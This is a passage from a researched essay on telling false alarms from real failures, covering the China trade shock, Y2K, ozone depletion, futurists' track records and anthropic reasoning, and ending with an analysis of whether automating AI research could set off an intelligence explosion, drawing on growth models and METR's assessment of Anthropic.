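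One reason for the disagreement is that a comparison between towns can't measure anything that affects all of them equally. If one town loses 5% of its jobs and another loses 2%, the imports may have caused the 3-point difference. But cheaper parts might also have created jobs in both towns, and the comparison wouldn't show them. Autor and his co-authors say that their estimates are relative. In a Brookings Institution interview about *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), Hanson said that nothing in the paper challenges the idea that free trade raises national output. The local results are therefore much more reliable than any national figure.

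A slower rise in imports would probably have done less harm, and the retirement rate gives a rough idea of the limit. If factory workers stay for forty years, about 2.5% retire each year, so an industry can shrink at that pace without dismissing anyone. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, or 4% a year, from all causes, not only imports. Many of those jobs also disappeared when whole factories closed, which put workers of all ages out of work at once.

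Rising imports from China affected countries differently. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because their exports to China grew strongly. In Japan, areas that specialised in the affected industries gained jobs, partly because their firms could buy cheap Chinese components.

### What the failures share

| Case | Was capacity known beforehand? | How fast the pressure built up | How long a response took | Recovery |
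|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | Yes, within about 20% | Two to three weeks | Nearly four weeks from quarantine to the peak | Months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Poorly | One to two days | More than seven months for an enforcement agreement | Days for depositors, never for the bank |
| Northern cod | Badly overestimated | Years | Five years or more for a cod to mature | Incomplete after 34 years |
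| American towns | Estimated for states, too optimistically | About seven years | A decade for new jobs to replace the old | Most places by 2019, workers only in part |

Lombardy's doctors had counted their beds and still ran out, although other Italian regions that had also counted theirs had enough. The count did let Lombardy's doctors warn which resource would run out, roughly when, and what would not be enough to stop it. The estimates of how American states adjust were averages over past job losses, and they gave no comparable warning about particular towns in 2000.

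Some of the failures took years. The cod and the factory towns declined slowly enough to allow several rounds of official advice. Even short-term forecasts can be inaccurate, as the Lombardy projections differed by a factor of 17 after only 13 days.

In all four cases, the absorber could not grow as fast as the pressure on it. This feature best distinguishes them from the cases that escaped. The banks that survived their runs could borrow within hours. German exporters found new customers while imports were rising. The cod themselves recovered in the 1980s, after the catch had fallen. The copper mines behind the Simon–Ehrlich bet had decades to expand. Because it is easy to say afterwards that an absorber grew too slowly, a forecaster has to estimate its response time in advance and compare it with the time left. That was possible for Lombardy's hospital beds and the Federal Reserve's enforcement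 agreement, which both had known lead times.

Each failure was also local, which made recovery easier. Lombardy sent patients to other regions, and the federal government could guarantee the deposits at two failed banks. When about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, there was no federal deposit insurance, many depositors lost savings, and the economy took most of the decade to recover. But local failures don't always recover quickly. No outside help could replace the lost northern cod, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that a neighbouring stock, in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, is at 30% of its critical limit after 35 years below it.

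How long recovery takes seems to depend on whether the overload damaged the system that was absorbing the change. Lombardy's hospital beds were as good as before once the patients had left, although the staff were exhausted. Overfishing removed the fish that would have bred the next generation. In the factory towns, lost jobs cut tax revenue and public services, which made the towns less attractive to new employers.

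For two of the cases, we know how many similar regions or banks did not cross the limit. On 3 April 2020, two of Italy's 21 regions and autonomous provinces were short of intensive-care beds. In March 2023, two of the 22 American banks that suffered runs failed, and more than 4,000 other American banks had no run.

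## Separate false alarms from averted failures and weigh the record

A false alarm and an averted failure look alike afterwards, so telling them apart takes evidence about what would have happened if nobody had acted. Researchers can look at what happened to people who ignored the warning, as they have tried to do for the year 2000 computer problem, or calculate what would have happened if everyone had ignored it, as they have tried to do for the ozone layer.

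### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they might take the year to be 1900 and reject a valid bank card or get someone's age wrong. Organisations fix software errors all the time, but people feared that this one, known as Y2K, would cause too many errors at once for programmers to keep up, and that each failed system would bring down others. Very little went wrong on the day, but *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Martyn Thomas, 2017) puts the worldwide cost of preparing at $300 billion to $500 billion.

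In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because those who spent little did about as well as those who spent a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American businesses were not ready. Quiggin found no significant disruption in any of these groups. He thinks most organisations should have waited for errors to appear and then fixed them.

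Quiggin also thinks people could have known this by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, and only 10% on 1 January 2000. That spread alone made a sudden overload less likely. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures. This inference holds only if a fair number of systems entered 1999 unrepaired, and he believes they did.

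An audit of Cambridge University supports him. Three weeks before the new year, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults found there would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. Anderson wrote too early to be influenced by hindsight, and he had not started out as a firm sceptic, since in July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%.

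### Whether other people's repairs protected Italy

Defenders of Y2K spending argue that repairs made elsewhere helped protect Italy, much as an unvaccinated child usually stays healthy in a vaccinated town, so Italy's experience doesn't show the spending was useless. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that ran power grids, water networks and pipelines, so one manufacturer's repair could protect customers in many countries. When Italy's coordinator began to check with the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with them, apparently without anyone telling the government. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* adds that Motorola paid for overtime to keep Italian radio and paging networks running over the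 new year.

Late starters also paid less for repairs. Martyn Thomas recalls that early estimates were $1 to $2 per line of code, and that automated tools later cut the cost to a few pennies.

Italy also spent more than people often suppose. The widely quoted figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of its coordinating body, as Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out. One estimate for the whole country in 1999 is $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line (a rough substitute for the number of computers), compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela.

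Quiggin answers part of this well. If safety had depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, foreigners could hardly have done it for the Italians. If a limited number of central repairs was enough, Australia could have copied Italy and saved much of its A$12 billion. But somebody still had to make the central repairs, and comparing countries can't show what would have happened if nobody had. Even the Cambridge audit has this weakness, because suppliers had sent patches for the university's most expensive equipment.

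Tests on single systems are better evidence, because repairs to other systems don't affect the result. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut down the reactor. Chrysler tried the same at a car plant, and the security system let nobody in or out. Repair teams also missed some faults. From January 2000, a program in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

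Other tests showed that predictions of a general collapse relied on a failure rate at least 2,000 times too high. Early projections had 2 to 3% of the chips inside lifts, pumps and other machinery failing, but by late 1999 testing had brought the figure down to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

Y2K warnings of serious faults in some hospitals, power stations and payment systems described a failure that was averted, but warnings that society would collapse were a false alarm.

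Nobody has settled how much of the money was wasted. Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research firm IDC estimated hype had cost $70 billion. A New Zealand official objected that IDC was comparing rich countries with places such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin complains in *Y2K* that almost nobody seriously researched the question and that both sides still claim to have been right. Many of the people judging this had a stake in the answer. Martyn Thomas had led a consultancy's Y2K services, and Quiggin had predicted in print that little would happen.

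The incentives Quiggin describes are another reason to discount officials' satisfaction with the work. A manager who argued for doing less would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who overspent could credit the quiet new year to the spending. According to Newsday, John Koskinen, who led the American effort, testified that everyone he knew who had worked on it believed they had avoided a major risk, but they would probably have believed that whether or not the work had prevented serious failures.

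Preparing for a false alarm can still be reasonable. Umpleby says that repairs usually cost a firm less than 1% of its operating revenue. Suppose a firm in 1998 saw a 5% chance of failures that would cost it half a year's revenue. Its expected loss was 2.5% of a year's revenue, so paying 1% to avoid it made sense. By late 1999, a firm with no critical systems had better information and could reasonably have stopped preparing.

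### A simulated world without ozone controls

The whole world shares the ozone layer, so no country could serve as a comparison. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy this ozone. Governments agreed to limit these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out.

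Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting gases and production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at middle northern latitudes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, so scientists who measured only there would have had very little warning.

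A simulation of something that never happened is only as good as its mechanism. This one has four main steps.

1. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine then gives that oxygen up to a loose oxygen atom, ClO + O → Cl + O₂, and is free to attack more ozone.

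Chemists had measured these reactions in laboratories. In 1987, measurements from aircraft flying into the ozone hole that forms over Antarctica each spring showed that ClO, the product of the third step, rose steeply where ozone fell. Reactions on cloud particles speed up ozone destruction over Antarctica, and the same kind of reaction causes the tropical collapse in the simulation. Concentrations of the gases have fallen as expected since governments restricted them, according to Newman in Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. The population doomsday formula never had independent support of this kind.

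The simulation's later decades are a less convincing guide to what the warning prevented. In them, companies make more CFCs every year while two thirds of the ozone disappears, and people would surely have reacted before then. But without understanding the chemistry, they would not have known what to ban. The main CFCs also stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so a ban in 2040 would have left much of the gas there for the rest of the century. This was an averted failure, though its exact size is uncertain, because governments signed the treaty in response to the warning, before most people could have noticed any harm to themselves.

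### Scores for past futurists

Few people have scored old forecasts systematically. In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he chose them because he wanted people who had thought about technology but were not famous merely for having been right. About 45% of their roughly 360 clear predictions came true. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

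The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group, mostly professional futurists, and was much less impressed. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%. He found the predictions of John Naisbitt, who wrote about social trends, too vague to score, and said much the same of Toffler's. According to *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary of his work, Luu treats this poor record as evidence against present attempts to forecast the distant future. Karnofsky had concluded, more hopefully, that thoughtful people can do reasonably well.

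The results of an older test fall between the two. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Open Philanthropy calls one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. It listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. The panel found that about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in each other field.

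These percentages are hard to compare because a score depends on how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can score 95% by predicting that things will stay much as they are, while a forecaster who is right about one in three things that everybody else thought impossible is very good. A fair score would compare each forecast with what a well-informed person would have guessed at the time, which is hard to reconstruct decades later. Most of the forecasts are also about which devices will exist, not whether people will be able to cope with them.

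Technological trends don't always continue smoothly. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a search for sudden jumps in technology. It found ten clear cases in which a single advance on some measure equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked mainly where people suspected a jump, so the figures don't give the odds for a typical technology, but they show that people may occasionally have to absorb a century's worth of change at once.

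### Why famous failures mislead

Collections of failed predictions can't show how often warnings fail. Suppose forecasters issue 100 warnings, of which 20 come true, 30 prompt people to avert the failure and 50 are false alarms. A collector would pick from the other 80, mixing the warnings that worked with those that were wrong. The collection would look the same if 90 of the 100 had come true, since ten failures are enough for an article.

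In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and agreed about only four: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. They judged that about a third of the 88 were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Acid rain, for example, which was on the critics' list, had damaged high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States, as Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

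The review's count of four false alarms is too low for present purposes, because it includes only supposed dangers that a government had regulated. It excludes the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, for example, because no government acted on it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review also called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. The review shows how unreliable the critics' lists were, but it can't give the share of all warnings that are false, because it started from those lists.

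### Failures that nobody could record

No historical record includes human extinction, because nobody would be left to write one. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was, and called the effect the anthropic shadow.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and in a given period 10% of them suffer a catastrophe that kills everyone in nine cases out of ten. Afterward, 900 planets have escaped it, 10 have survived it, and 90 are empty. Historians on the 910 planets that are still inhabited find a catastrophe in the records of only 10, about 1%. If they take that as the risk, their estimate is about a ninth of the true 10%.

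In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas denies that this biases estimates made from the historical record. One argument for his view starts from the fact that survival is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but he should still suspect that the shooters meant to miss.

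The dispute is over whether your own survival may count as evidence, and philosophers have not settled it. Suppose a catastrophe strikes either 10% or 1% of planets per period, is equally deadly in both cases, and has not struck your planet in 20 periods. The chance of such a record is 12% (0.9²⁰) if the risk is high and 82% (0.99²⁰) if it is low, so the record favours the low risk by a factor of 6.7. If you first assume that your planet must have survived, as in the shadow argument, the factor shrinks to about 1.2. The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* sides with Thomas but calls its own position extremely uncertain.

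The problem matters only for disasters that leave few or no survivors. It doesn't distort the history of bank runs or collapsed fisheries, which leave plenty of witnesses. But a long record of getting through such troubles is little evidence that people will avoid a failure they couldn't survive.

### The cases against the checks

The table applies the checks to the main historical and scientific cases. The "Slower" check is whether the same total change would have been safe, or much safer, at a lower speed.

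| Claim | Testable as stated? | Did the trend last? | Did the absorber keep up? | Slower and safe? | Did people know the limit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population always presses on food (1798) | Yes | No | Not before 1800, yes since | Yes | No | Roughly right before 1800, wrong since |
| Infinite population in 2026 | Yes | No | Mostly | No | No | False alarm |
| Hundreds of millions starve, 1970–85 | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes | No | False alarm |
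| Future shock by 2000 | Only when rewritten | Mostly not | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | No | False alarm, as rewritten |
| Mass unemployment from automation (1964) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No | False alarm |
| Social collapse on 1 January 2000 | Yes | Fixed date | Yes | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Faults in critical systems in 2000 | Yes | Fixed date | Yes, after early repairs | Yes | Yes, from tests | Averted failure |
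| Loss of the ozone layer | Yes | Until the treaty | No | Mostly no | Only roughly | Averted failure |
| Lombardy runs out of intensive-care beds | Yes | Long enough | No | Yes | Yes, nearly | Came true |
| Silicon Valley Bank fails | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Poorly | Came true |
| Northern cod collapse | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Came true |
| Imports overwhelm factory towns | Few people predicted it | Until about 2007 | Not for a decade | Probably | No | Happened with little warning |
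| Warming outruns evolution | Yes, species by species | So far | So far, in some birds | Yes | Very roughly | Undecided |
| Coral reefs pass a global threshold | Partly | So far | No | Partly | Only a range | Undecided, though reefs are declining |
| Atlantic circulation collapses by mid-century | Yes | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Partly | No | Undecided |

These cases are famous or unusually well documented, so the share of false alarms among them doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong. They are more useful for seeing which checks distinguish false alarms from the other cases. Precision doesn't distinguish them, because the population and famine forecasts were among the most testable and both were wrong. Knowing the limit doesn't either, since nobody knew how much fishing the cod could stand. In every false alarm where the outcome is clear, whatever had to absorb the change mostly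 kept up with it.

The failures that came true were also smaller in scale. They struck a region, a bank, a fishery and a set of towns, while the false alarms mostly concerned whole societies or the world. Large systems have more ways to respond. But if the whole world had failed, there might have been no one left to compile the table.

### How to combine the evidence

A forecaster usually has to judge a new claim from a rough success rate and a few pieces of evidence. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by how strongly each piece of evidence favours it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

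Suppose one warning in ten comes true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. We then observe two signs. The first appears with 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The second appears with 60% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, so it multiplies them by 3. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 3 to 9, or 12 to 9, which is a probability of 12/21, about 57%.

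It is easier to see what happens if the two are not independent by counting 1,000 warnings.

| Warnings | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With the first sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| With both signs, if independent | 48 | 36 | 57% |
| With both signs, if they overlap | 60 | 90 | 40% |

The last row applies when, for example, two studies use the same temperature record. An error in the record can produce both signs at once, so half of the false warnings with the first sign also have the second, instead of a fifth. Three quarters of the true warnings have it, so once you know about the first sign, the second multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. If the second study merely repeated the first, it would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 31%.

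The starting odds matter at least as much. Given the same two independent signs, someone who thinks one warning in a hundred comes true ends up with an 11% chance that this one will, while someone who thinks one in four does ends up with 80%. They disagree only about the record of past warnings, and so far nobody has scored enough warnings of this kind to show whose estimate is closer.

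## Apply the checks to the claim that AI research will speed itself up

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

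He was wrong about the date, and his reasoning has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine won't necessarily do so quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, improvements may keep coming but further and further apart.

Later versions of the argument deal with this gap without requiring a machine that is better at everything. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop. AI systems take over more of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a better model can be used in the research almost at once, while a new chip factory takes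 years to build.

AI could make the research workforce very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Current models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current models, the same chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands.

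### The growth equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here the exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

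1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good then supports twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*.
2. Substituting this gives d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β), where *c* = *k*^λ.
3. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *cA*^(λ−β).
4. The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

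The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles.

The dividing line is one doubling of quality per doubling of cumulative effort, because each doubling of effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If a doubling of effort yields exactly one doubling of quality, the workforce also doubles, so the next doubling of effort takes the same time. If it yields more, the next one takes less time and progress accelerates. If it yields less, the next one takes longer and progress slows.

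Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of quality takes 12 months. If β = 0.8, the returns are 1.25 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87). Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 92 months. If β = 1.2, the returns are 0.83 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

| Doublings of quality | Improvement | Months if returns are 1.25 | Months if returns are 1 | Months if returns are 0.83 |
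|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 69 | 120 | 244 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 87 | 240 | 1,229 |
| All | no finite value | 92 | never | never |

The accelerating case follows the same kind of curve as the population doomsday formula, and it must break down for the same reason. Chan and colleagues accept that returns will drop below one as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Even when progress is slowing, the total gain can be large. In the last column, the software has improved more than fortyfold by month 92.

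### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented the first brake in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers in one field after another. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

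The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than people who cite them suggest. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of effort came with around five doublings of transistors. People designed the chips, and the number of designers grew slowly, so progress did not become explosive. Better chips helped the designers but could not replace them. High returns lead to an explosion only if the technology itself does the research.

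For AI, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out fading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers. Computing power grew fast in the same years, and some of the gains they credited to software probably came from bigger computers. That would make their estimates of the returns too high. They also left out most of the improvements companies make to a model after its initial training, which would bias the estimates downward.

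### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether more thinking can make up for a lack of computing power. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table uses their formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, to show how much research gets done if the number of researchers grows while computing power stays fixed.

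| Researchers | Research if σ = 0.5 | Research if σ = 1 | Research if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is above one, clever planning can replace experiments, and returns above one are enough for an explosion. If σ is below one, even unlimited researchers would soon run out of chips to test their ideas on. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves. If σ is exactly one and the inputs have equal weight, an explosion requires returns above two, which is higher than any central estimate for AI.

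To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means that staff and chips replace each other easily. When they allowed for the possibility that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the newest models, which keep growing, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

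The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, because their only source was a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Chan and colleagues reviewed the question a year later and still called the evidence mixed.

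### Tasks that only people can do

As AI speeds up some parts of research, the other parts take up a larger share of the time. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and nothing could substitute for the other tenth, all the human researchers could move to that tenth. Research would go ten times as fast, but no faster until AI learned to do more of the work.

Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, has to grow fast enough that the tasks left to people don't slow down the research. Efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip, also has to grow, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to capability and the returns to efficiency must each be above one.

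AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold. The estimated return is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of the workforce, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate takes more steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that nothing else affects the difficulty. But a good researcher may need only ten minutes to choose which project to drop,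 and AI may still be unable to do it.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and therefore the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Its most useful result is that the speed of efficiency gains is the most important thing to measure. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

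### How far above one

If returns are only slightly above one, people would not recognise the result as an explosion. The next table shows how much the software must improve before progress is ten times as fast as at the start, using the growth equation with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Returns | Each doubling compared with the last | Improvement needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
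| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 2,000 trillion-fold | 20 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 100,000-fold | 7 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3,000-fold | 5 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 130-fold | 3 years |

At returns of 1.07, software would almost certainly reach its physical limits before the acceleration became substantial. At 1.9, a 130-fold improvement is enough for substantial acceleration, which is much easier to imagine.

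Chan and colleagues get a faster speed-up. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training, and average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 24% less time than the last. Within about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

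A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ can't exceed one, and so does Tadepalli. Setting λ to 1 with the same returns only raises the calculated time from 17 months to 23.

Training time is a more serious problem. A large training run can take three months or more, but in the calculation, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Companies would have to make most of the later gains without waiting for a full-length run. They can improve an existing model after its initial training, and more efficient methods shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

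### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

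The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

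A faster climb could have many causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

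Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which a sceptic would most want to read. He also points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models the company has not released.

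Small differences around a factor of two don't mean much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

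### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is one, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra settles on about ten times after allowing for ideas having become harder to find.

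The researcher Thomas Kwa gave a much lower figure in a July note published by METR (2026), guessing that researchers would need to work only about 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the note. The gap between 3.5 and 10 suggests how little anyone knows about how labour turns into progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are bad at estimating speed-ups. METR (2026), which runs its own surveys of AI use, says the worst problem with these surveys is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

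Counting code is not much better. Kwa's note lists reasons why ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much research. AI may write longer programs to do the same job, and researchers may ask for code they would not have thought worth writing themselves.

### How much of the research AI agents can do

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

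| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

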